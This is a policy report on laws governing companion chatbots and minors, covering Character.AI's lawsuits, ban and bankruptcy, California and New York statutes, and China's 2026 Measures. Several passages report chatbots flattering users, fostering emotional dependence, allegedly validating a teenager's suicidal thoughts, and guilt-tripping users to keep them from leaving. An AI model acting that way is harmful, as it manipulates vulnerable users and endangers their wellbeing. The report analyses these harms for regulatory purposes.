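The higher age rating came before any of these lawsuits or laws. So did a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases. The company said in October 2024 that it had recently added the pop-up. But both changes came after Sewell's death, and the company may have expected legal trouble.

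Litigation is the most plausible reason for the changes announced in October and December 2024. No American state had a companion law then, and both announcements came within days of a new suit. The timing is limited evidence, though, because the company must have started some of the work earlier to have a separate model designed and tested within two days. The suits probably influenced when it announced the changes and how quickly it finished them.

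The ban is harder to attribute to one cause. Bloomberg Government linked it to both lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. In September, senators heard Garcia and other parents testify, and the Federal Trade Commission began questioning the company. California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October, but neither that law nor New York's requires companies to keep minors out. On 28 October, the day before the company announced the ban, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company cited questions from regulators and news reports about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content filters worked perfectly.

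Conway's ruling gave Character.AI another reason to act, besides the threat of stricter laws. Her list of possible design defects included the failure to confirm users' ages, so every month without a real age check increased the company's exposure to new claims. No companion law then in force in the United States required it to end open-ended chat for minors. China's rule against virtual intimate relationships for minors, by contrast, applies to every provider, whether or not it has been sued.

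### How well the ban holds

Character.AI adopted its ban on open-ended chat for minors voluntarily, so it could also abandon it. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general argued in court on 14 October 2026 that the ban covered only users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that users could get around it, that it didn't extend to Stories and that a new owner could reverse it.

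The attorneys general were in a dispute with the company, and their filing doesn't establish how many teenagers were getting past the checks. But Italy's data protection authority had also found the checks inadequate when it fined the company that July, more than seven months after the ban took effect.

Teenagers who did lose their chats had plenty of alternatives. When Common Sense Media surveyed American children in March 2026, four months after the ban, many had confided in AI, and ChatGPT was the most popular tool. This suggests that one company's ban can't keep teenagers away from emotional conversations with AI, just as China's gaming limits left children free to watch short videos. The survey doesn't establish, however, that Character.AI's former users moved to ChatGPT.

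### Kentucky's suit and the bankruptcy

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, the day after the families' settlement filing. By mid-October he was the only state attorney general to have sued, although several others had been investigating the company since Garcia's suit and had tried to negotiate terms with it. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board brought a separate action over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor.

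Coleman alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that it collected children's data without parental consent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), he cites chatbots based on characters from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street as evidence that the platform was built to attract children. These claims are also unproven. He seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation.

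On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its finances were a bigger problem than the lawsuits. In 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its legal costs a contributing factor but described a business that was unsustainable even without them.

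The bankruptcy put users' conversations up for sale along with the app. Attorneys general asked that any buyer keep limits on minors' open-ended chats, use age checks that don't rely only on a typed birthday, and let users delete their data before a sale. The draft contract for bidders contained none of the states' nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Oregon's attorney general objected that a buyer could ignore users' deletion requests and resell their chats (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*).

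Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the bidding for the app with an offer of over $32 million. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies its backer as the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Disney, which had earlier demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters, bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026.

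In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the buyer will receive no accounts or data from users under 18. It also says that the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but mentions no binding promise to keep the ban on open-ended chat for minors. The data promise depends on the same age records as the ban. The attorneys general believe that the company probably recorded many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025. If they are right, those children's chats will go to the buyer with the adults' accounts.

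## California and New York: from disclosure rules to bans on features for minors

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was voluntary, but California and New York have been moving towards rules for every company. The states' 2025 laws mostly required notices and a plan for helping suicidal users. Their 2026 laws restrict what a chatbot may say to a minor and what it may remember, and California's also limits how long it may talk. These restrictions were not yet in force in early December 2026. New York's start on 1 January 2027, and most of California's start on 1 July 2027.

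### The laws of 2025

New York's first companion law requires chatbots to remind users of every age that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for referring suicidal users to a crisis service. The attorney general enforces the law, which does not regulate the chatbot's personality or how many hours people spend with it.

California's first law is less demanding about notices to adults. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company that offers a companion chatbot must disclose that it is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. An app that openly sells AI companions could argue that it needs no notice, as it could under the EU's AI Act. The law firm Skadden notes in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the statute doesn't explain how to apply this test,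 and suggests that companies disclose anyway because users can sue.

SB 243 adds protections for users the operator knows are minors. Besides the break reminders and the measures against sexually explicit images, the operator must tell these users that they are talking to AI and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from saying that they should engage in sexual conduct. These rules might not cover written erotic role-play with a 15-year-old.

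For users of all ages, operators must have and publish a protocol to prevent suicidal content, which includes referring people to a crisis line. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made.

### What SB 243 lost

Senator Steve Padilla's original bill was considerably stronger. The April 2025 version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) required reasonable steps to prevent a chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

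Slot machines keep people playing with unpredictable rewards, since any pull might pay out. A companion chatbot's reward might be a sudden declaration of affection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) gives unsolicited messages such as "I miss you" as an example. The clause on engagement was broader. Xiaoice's developers tested new features by whether they raised CPS and the number of active users, and the clause could have restricted features chosen that way.

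| Provision | Bill in July 2025 | Law signed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards and raising engagement | Reasonable steps to prevent both | No rule |
| AI reminder | All users, at the start and every three hours | Users who might think the chatbot human; known minors, every three hours |
| Audit | Regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary | None |
| Annual figures on suicide | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to a crisis service |
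| Exemptions | Customer-service bots | Also productivity tools, some video-game characters and some smart speakers |

Before the change, the annual figures would have shown how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The number of referrals is a weak measure of the product's safety because it can rise either when more users are in danger or when the company gets better at noticing them.

Legislators made most of these cuts on 4 September 2025, about a week before the final votes. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) lists them and notes that the bill lost some of its support as a result. The clause on rewards and engagement was also gone by then but isn't on that list, so legislators may have dropped it earlier in the summer.

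The advocacy group Tech Oversight withdrew its support over the September changes. It objected to the loss of the audits, the new exemptions, the delay in reporting and the requirement that an operator actually know a user is a minor, which it said companies "can easily ignore". It said the bill had become "little more than value signaling".

### The arguments over the bill

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed SB 243 on free-speech grounds. It argued that the clause on rewards and engagement would restrict what chatbots could say to everyone, including adults, and doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify this. It also considered the requirement for a suicide protocol too vague for companies to know what would be sufficient. The EFF objected to the required warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors as too broad, because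 it assumed that all such chatbots pose a risk.

The strongest of these objections was about adults. A lonely 40-year-old may want a chatbot that says it misses him, and the bill's supporters mostly cited harm to children. Legislators could have addressed the objection by limiting the clause to minors, as they did with similar rules a year later.

Trade groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, mainly objected to the definition of a companion chatbot. They asked whether an AI system that ran a mock job interview would be "meeting a user's social needs". They also thought general assistants didn't need to keep reminding people that they were talking to AI. The Assembly committee replied that people become attached to general assistants too, and cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. It interpreted "social needs" as the need for friendship, love and family,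 which a mock interview doesn't meet. That interpretation is sensible, but the statute doesn't state it, so a court could read the phrase differently.

The trade groups also complained about the cost of audits and reports. The committee answered that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal messages and probably counted them. It added that outside audits would mean companies "aren't grading their own homework". Finally, the industry wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer, because a technical glitch that delayed a reminder could otherwise expose a company to private lawsuits. The final law dropped the audit requirement but kept the private right of action.

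The amendments led the Computer and Communications Industry Association to support SB 243, which it had opposed, while Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight switched their support to a stricter bill, AB 1064, according to CalMatters (2025). Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. The Assembly passed the final version by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025).

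### The veto of AB 1064

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 regulated the chatbot's behaviour. An operator could offer a companion chatbot to a child only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six things, which the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
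- offering unsupervised therapy, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of facts or safety
- optimising engagement at the expense of the other safeguards.

The word "capable" caused the difficulty. A company can make bad replies from a language model very rare, but it can hardly rule them out. If a million minors each received 20 replies a day, and one reply in 100,000 validated something dangerous, the chatbot would give 200 dangerous replies a day, and the company could not honestly describe it as incapable of them. Industry groups argued that a company offering a general assistant could comply only by shutting out everyone under 18.

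Governor Gavin Newsom largely agreed when he vetoed the bill in October 2025. He wrote that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors", and that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely. He pointed to SB 243, which he had just signed, and promised to work with legislators on a new bill the next year.

In his veto message, Newsom probably overstated the risk that AB 1064 would lead to a total ban. The bill used New York's 2025 definition, which covers only chatbots that combine memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue. A company could have exempted a homework assistant by removing any one of these features for children. Newsom's objection was stronger for products that kept all three, because their makers would have had to promise something they couldn't deliver.

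### California's second attempt

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. Child-safety and civil society groups criticised both the measure and how it was proposed, and the two organisations halted the effort. Padilla's new bill, SB 1119, built on the same framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

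Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its main part is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian who killed himself in 2025 at age 16. His family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to them for help. The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which plausibly covers ChatGPT.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces AB 1064's impossible promise with a duty to take "reasonable measures". From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits minors must take such measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour. Several concern dangerous or sexual content, medical treatment and advertising. The others restrict attachment features directly. To a minor, the chatbot may not:

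- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- express or simulate romantic interest
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discourage breaks, or suggest that the child needs to come back often
- ask for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- praise or flatter the child out of proportion to the context
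- encourage the child to hide their use or get around parental controls.

The new law restores, in narrower form, part of what was cut from SB 243. It bans some of the ways a chatbot might prolong conversations, but companies may still aim for longer ones.

SB 1119 also sets defaults that only a parent with a linked account can change. Each session ends after one hour, and a child may spend no more than two hours a day with one operator's companion chatbots. Push notifications and memory of past conversations are off, although users aged 16 and 17 may reopen old chats, and may have memory if the operator can keep it from weakening the safety measures. These defaults are much stricter than SB 243's reminder, which a child could dismiss. But a child who reaches the daily limit with one operator's chatbots can move to another's.

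The operator identifies minors using an age signal from the phone's operating system or the app store. If that fails, it must use the method in California's law on addictive social media feeds. It can also avoid checking ages by giving every user the children's protections. The operator may still mistake a child using a parent's phone for an adult.

Operators that exclude minors altogether are exempt from most of the law. They need only determine users' ages and publish a description of how they do it. Character.AI's ban would therefore comply if its age checks met the standard. Some companies may prefer banning minors to redesigning their chatbots. The law would then cause some of the exclusion that Newsom cited as his reason for vetoing AB 1064.

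When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify the child's parent, if their accounts are linked and this wouldn't endanger the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies must alert parents, but under the statute this is one of two options. Operators must, however, tell parents where practicable if they know that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations.

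### Assessments and audits

An operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The statute ties this assessment to releases, although GovBuddy's summary calls it annual. The operator must evaluate the risks of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must explain its methods, cite the public tests and research it used, and document what it did to reduce the risks. If it relied only on public tests, it must justify that choice. It doesn't need a regulator's approval before launch.

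Independent audits also returned. Each operator needs its first by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and another every two years. It also needs one before releasing a major change that its own assessment found riskier for children. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the lead auditor signs under penalty of perjury. The public sees only a high-level summary, but the attorney general can request the full report "for cause".

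Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. Character.AI would have been far below that threshold. The first audits will therefore cover companies such as OpenAI and Google, but not most dedicated companion apps, which rely most on emotional attachment. The version before the Assembly in June 2026 required annual audits and would have let researchers use anonymised audit data, but the final law includes neither provision.

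Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. There is no minimum like SB 243's $1,000 per violation.

The law also seems to leave a gap in early 2027. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour break reminder, and sets no separate date for the deletion. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so the old duties would end then, but the replacement duties start on 1 July. Unless another law covers the interval, operators will have no specific duty to give minors break reminders for six months. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the legislature was trying to strengthen these protections.

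OpenAI supported the law. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. In July, the industry groups still considered it too prescriptive. The final text gave them some of what they wanted, such as less frequent audits and no punitive damages.

### New York's twelve features

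New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is shorter and broader. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people can write or talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes practically every modern chatbot. The 2025 law plausibly exempted ChatGPT as a research or efficiency tool. The new law covers ChatGPT because it exempts such tools only if they can't discuss anything else.

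The law bans twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors. The table lists them in the statute's order, each beside the closest rule in SB 1119.

| New York: features that | California: closest rule |
|---|---|
| (a) suggest the chatbot is a real or fictional person or character that is human, alive or has human emotions | No claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| (b) state or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | No romantic interest or claims of a special relationship |
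| (c) present replies as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals | No pressure to return or to pay for the relationship; no rule on opinions |
| (d) flatter the user or engage in sycophancy | No excessive praise or flattery |
| (e) raise the user's emotions unprompted | No direct equivalent |
| (f) use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Memory off unless a parent allows it, with exceptions from age 16 |
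| (g) deceive minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings | As for (a) |
| (h) simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation | No equivalent |
| (i) promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | No encouragement of similar behaviour |
| (j) encourage secrecy, isolation or not seeking help | No discouraging the child from seeking help, and no encouraging concealment |
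| (k) put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | No general rule |
| (l) produce or facilitate sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

If a chatbot remembered from an earlier session that a 16-year-old was dreading an exam and asked her how it went, it would probably break (e) and (f). New York therefore bans the ordinary combination of memory and concern that makes a companion feel like a friend. Parents in New York can't permit it, whereas parents in California can turn memory on.

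Some of the wording also covers uses that few people would call dangerous. A teenager interviewing a simulated Abraham Lincoln for a history class is talking to a character that claims to have been human. A chatbot that introduces itself as her maths tutor implies a professional relationship. If she asks which of two poems is better, it may have to report what critics think instead of giving its own preference. The Business Council, a New York business group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier version, that the bill would affect educational and research tools and effectively ban minors from much useful technology.

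Supporters wanted a rule about design because companies choose how friendly and human their chatbots seem. The sponsors wrote the bill with Attorney General Letitia James, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, argued that without such a law, New York couldn't keep telling parents it took their children's safety seriously, and the Assembly passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

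The Business Council is right that the law is broad, but the law doesn't require companies to exclude minors. Companies could offer them a plain assistant that answers questions without a persona, affection or personal memory. There is little evidence on how much good a warm chatbot does for teenagers, so it is unclear whether this would be a serious loss.

### Age checks and penalties in New York

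In New York, an operator may offer the twelve kinds of features only if the user is not a known minor *and* the operator has used an approved method to establish this. The Business Council saw a contradiction between requiring age checks and defining a minor as someone the operator actually knows is a minor. In practice the second condition resolves this, because an operator that checks nobody's age may not offer the features to anyone and so gains nothing by not knowing its users' ages.

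The attorney general can write rules on age assurance. Until then, the method must reasonably guard against evasion. Operators can accept a user's word only if the user says they are under 18, so a typed adult birth date like the one Replika accepted would not be enough. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that works without a government identity document or lets the user remain anonymous to the operator. Companies may use the information only to determine age and must generally delete it at once.

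The rules also burden adults, because a 50-year-old who wants a companion that remembers his divorce must first prove his age. California avoids some of this by relying on age signals from phones and app stores, but these signals give less certainty about who is using the phone.

Only New York's attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. California counts violations per affected child, but New York's statute doesn't define whether a violation is a message, a user or a feature, so a company's potential liability is very hard to estimate. New York's 2025 law remains in force, so both adults and minors will still get reminders that they are talking to an AI from the companions it covers.

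### Other states

Many other states have passed or are considering chatbot laws. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counts 12 states that had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026, most recently Hawaii. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. Michigan's SB 760, which had passed one chamber, combines age assurance with restrictions on human-like emotional systems and on optimising engagement. It would let the attorney general and private individuals sue.

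These laws vary, which creates costs for a company that operates nationally. It could build different versions for different states or apply the strictest rules everywhere. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that California and New York had the most comprehensive laws so far. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), she suggests that other states could copy either approach when their legislatures return in 2027.

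States are also using older laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Under these laws, states have to prove deception or unfairness in each case.

### Washington

Unlike these laws, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry of September 2025 is meant to gather information, and it imposes no limits on features. The commission ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement, develop their characters, test for harm to children and enforce age limits. It can order such a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The answers could reveal design goals that outsiders rarely see, such as whether a company rewards its teams for longer conversations.

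Several members of Congress have proposed such limits. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, went further than either state. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks for chatbot users and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they are AI. It would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot that encourages minors to kill themselves or solicits them for sexual conduct. But ABC News reported at the end of October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, and the states were still acting without a federal law on companion chatbots.

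Congress could also override the states' laws. Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to pre-empt them.

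An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so California's and New York's laws stand unless Congress or a court acts. Trump's order exempted child-safety laws from the pre-emption he asked Congress to enact. That exemption would probably protect most of SB 1119. New York's law is more vulnerable to pre-emption because adults who don't prove their age also lose access to the features it bans for minors.

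### The First Amendment

The Constitution may be a bigger obstacle than Congress. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 243 explains the two main tests. A law is content-based if officials have to examine a message to decide whether someone broke it. Such a law usually fails, because the state must show that it serves a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, but it needn't be the least restrictive option. Courts are also more lenient about factual disclosures in commerce, so AI reminders are relatively safe.

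California's one-hour limit looks content-neutral because an official can check it by measuring time alone. But to enforce a ban on flattery, someone has to read "You're the most interesting person I've talked to all day" and decide whether it is flattery, proportionate praise or a line in a story. Restrictions on romantic interest, emotional appeals and personal opinions require the same kind of judgment. If chatbot output is speech, many of the new restrictions are therefore content-based.

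Minors have free-speech rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The state had relied on studies that found a correlation between violent games and aggression, but the Court wanted proof that the games caused harm. The evidence on companion chatbots has a similar weakness, since neither the surveys nor the settled lawsuits established that chatbots caused the harm.

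The states have a better case on sexual material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, because states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them. That reasoning supports category (l) in New York's law and an age check to enforce it, but it gives much less support to an age check for a chatbot that remembers a user's exam.

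A company challenging New York's law could cite California's, arguing that defaults that parents control are a less restrictive way to protect children than a ban that no parent can lift. New York could answer that many parents never set up such controls, but California's defaults apply even when no parent has linked an account.

Vague wording is a separate problem, because companies must be able to tell what a law forbids. Gluck told ABC News that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Regulations from the attorney general could make the categories more precise, but a ban on emotional appeals would still depend on what the chatbot says.

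Recent cases suggest that courts will treat the provisions differently. By April 2025 they had blocked two earlier California laws, one on children's online privacy and design and one on addictive feeds, but that September a federal appeals court let most of the feed law stand. The states can also argue that chatbot output isn't speech, since the judge in Garcia's case against Character.AI declined at that stage to hold that it was. Both new statutes let a court strike down one provision and keep the rest, so New York could lose its ban on chatbots' personal opinions and still enforce its ban on encouraging suicide.

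## China's 2026 rules for human-like AI services

China's 2026 Measures cover users of every age and have been in force since 15 July 2026, whereas California's and New York's newest restrictions protect only minors, and most have yet to take effect. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025, and its notice set a deadline of 25 January for comments. The CAC and four other government bodies issued the final version on 10 April. It differs from the draft on several important points, such as who must step in when a user talks about suicide and whether a 16-year-old may have a virtual partner.

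The Chinese government wants more of these services as well as safer ones. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports an official explanation of the draft by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Li noted that the State Council's "AI+" plan calls for faster development of companion AI to help build a "warmer" society. He said the new rules aim to uphold human dignity, prevent addiction and dependence, and protect life and health. His examples of harm were foreign, including the Character.AI lawsuits and Italy's case against Replika. Dong and Wang cite a Chinese example from June 2025, when Chinese media reported that AI chat apps including Zhumengdao had serious safety problems and had led a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

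### Scope

Article 2 limits the Measures to AI services that imitate a person and offer the public in China ongoing emotional interaction through text, pictures, sound or video. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of all 32 articles, lists care, companionship and support as examples of this interaction.

Education and research tools, like work assistants, are exempt only if they involve no ongoing emotional interaction. A maths tutoring app would lose its exemption if it also became a child's confidant. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Han Kun, treats "ongoing" as the key word, one that excludes a single chat with a customer-service bot but covers long-term companionship.

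Lawyers disagree about whether the Measures apply to companies based outside China. Latham & Watkins thinks they probably don't, because the 2023 generative AI measures expressly mention foreign providers and the new text doesn't. Jia and Long (2026), commenting on the draft, thought its wording could cover services offered from abroad to people in China, and the final text keeps that part of the wording. The question matters less for phone apps, because app stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

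### Banned conduct and banned goals

Two of the prohibitions in Article 8 deal directly with the emotional bond. Providers may not cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Duan and colleagues think the second prohibition could cover pressure to spend money and bad investment advice.

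Other items ban verbal abuse, content that encourages self-harm, and attempts to extract secrets or personal information. Content for minors must not lead them to copy dangerous behaviour, develop extreme moods or pick up bad habits. The first item in the article bans a long list of political and criminal content.

Duan and colleagues explain the rule on catering to users by arguing that people who get used to a chatbot's endless patience may expect the same from friends and become worse at dealing with them. Dong and Wang cite experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which sycophantic AI made people less inclined to repair their relationships and more dependent on the AI.

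The rule may be hard to apply, however, because it appears to require all three of excessive catering to users, dependence or addiction, and damage to real relationships. Suppose a chatbot tells a man every evening that he is right to be angry with his sister. If he comes to rely on these talks but still has lunch with her every Sunday, the company may not have broken the rule. New York's ban on chatbots flattering minors has no such conditions, but it doesn't protect adults.

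Article 10 bans providers from pursuing goals such as replacing social contact or inducing dependence. Providers must also be able to warn users about excessive dependence, guide them on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health.

Xiaoice's developers aimed to maximize expected CPS. A company with that aim today could argue that it wanted enjoyable conversations and that any dependence was a side effect. The ban on goals might not stop it. Officials would have some evidence, because the safety assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service.

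### When a user is in danger

Article 12 requires providers to ask users to register and give their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Article 13 requires providers to identify safety risks while protecting privacy, and sets two levels of response.

If a user shows extreme mood swings, the chatbot must produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in to help and promptly tell the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies when the provider finds that a user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, for instance when a pensioner is about to send her savings to a fraudster.

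Unlike the 2025 laws of California and New York, the Measures don't specifically require a referral to a crisis line. They also make no exception for a user whose emergency contact is part of the danger. If a woman registers her husband's number and later tells the chatbot that his violence makes her want to die, the company could call him. California's SB 1119 avoids the equivalent problem for children by allowing an operator to refer a child to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent.

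### Minors and older people

Article 14 bans virtual intimate relationships for minors, so a 10-year-old can't have a virtual grandmother even if her parents approve. Yet Article 6 encourages companies to develop human-like AI for childcare.

The article is less clear about virtual friends, because it names relatives and partners as examples of intimate relationships and leaves the list open. If a friend doesn't count, a 15-year-old may have one without her parents' consent, since the Measures require it for other companion services only when the child is under 14.

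Providers must offer a mode for minors with settings for reality reminders and time limits. China already required many online services to have such a mode. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Unlike California's new law, the Measures themselves do not specify a number of hours.

The rules don't prescribe a method of age assurance either. The provider must take "effective measures" to identify minors without violating users' privacy. When it identifies a minor, it must switch the account to minor mode or take other measures under national rules, and give the user a way to appeal. Article 17 also requires parental consent to process the personal information of children under 14, and audits of how the provider handles minors' data.

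For older users, Article 15 calls for guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings, and prompt answers to questions and requests for help. It doesn't limit the kinds of relationship a chatbot may offer them.

### Reminders and goodbyes

Article 18 gives providers three duties. The provider must tell every user that they are dealing with AI. If it finds that a user is becoming excessively dependent or addicted, it must remind them prominently that they are dealing with AI, for example with a pop-up. It must also remind every user to take a break after every two hours of continuous use.

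Companies must give the two-hour reminder to any user who talks for that long, including a new user on the first evening. Latham & Watkins' table of duties lists the reminder among the measures for users who show signs of dependence, which suggests that a company could wait until it noticed a problem. The article of the rules that requires the reminder contains no such condition.

The provider may deliver the break reminder in the dialogue. A virtual girlfriend could mention affectionately that two hours have passed, which interrupts the relationship much less than a notice from the company would. The Measures don't define "continuous". If a short break resets the clock, someone could talk for five and a half hours in one evening, in three conversations of an hour and 50 minutes each, without seeing a reminder.

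Article 19 restricts one attachment feature, pleading with users not to leave. When a user asks to exit by button, voice command or keyword, the service must stop promptly, and the provider may not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving. Xin's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) describes foreign research in which chatbots made departing users feel guilty or responsible so that they would stay.

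This rule protects adults as well as children. Its effect will depend on what counts as asking to leave. "Goodbye" plausibly does, but a user who mentions being bored and going to bed, as one Xiaoice user did, may not have asked to leave. If not, the chatbot could still answer by offering to send a song.

Under Article 20, a provider that closes its service must announce the closure in advance or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly. The article doesn't cover the removal of a single feature, so it would not have required Luka to warn Replika's users before removing erotic role-play, a change that many of them mourned.

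### Training on conversations

Article 16 lets users copy and delete their chats, and generally bars providers from sharing conversations with third parties without explicit consent. To train a model on conversations that contain sensitive personal information, the provider needs the user's separate consent, meaning a specific agreement to that use.

Duan and colleagues describe this more broadly. They advise that training human-like models on data requires separate consent, and that companies may have to change the usual opt-out system, in which they use conversations unless the user objects. But the article in the rules covers only sensitive information. Chinese privacy law puts medical details in that category, so a company needs separate consent to train on a message about stopping antidepressants, but not on one about what the user had for lunch.

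Still, the lawyers' cautious advice may suit companion apps. Users can go from talking about lunch to talking about antidepressants within a few lines, and software that sorts the messages will make mistakes. A company that wants to be safe has to ask every user for separate consent or leave many of its most useful conversations out of training.

### Assessments and penalties

Providers must assess a service when they launch it or add human-like features, when it reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly active users, when new technology changes it significantly, and when there are risks to national security or the public interest. The assessment report must cover training data, crisis response, complaints, the protection of minors and older people, and any serious problems the provider has had to correct. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect a provider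 on site.

A companion service may also need an ethics review. Duan and colleagues think human-like AI could well fall under separate rules from spring 2026. Those rules require outside experts to review research on systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. A company can avoid this second review if ethics was already a condition of another approval or filing.

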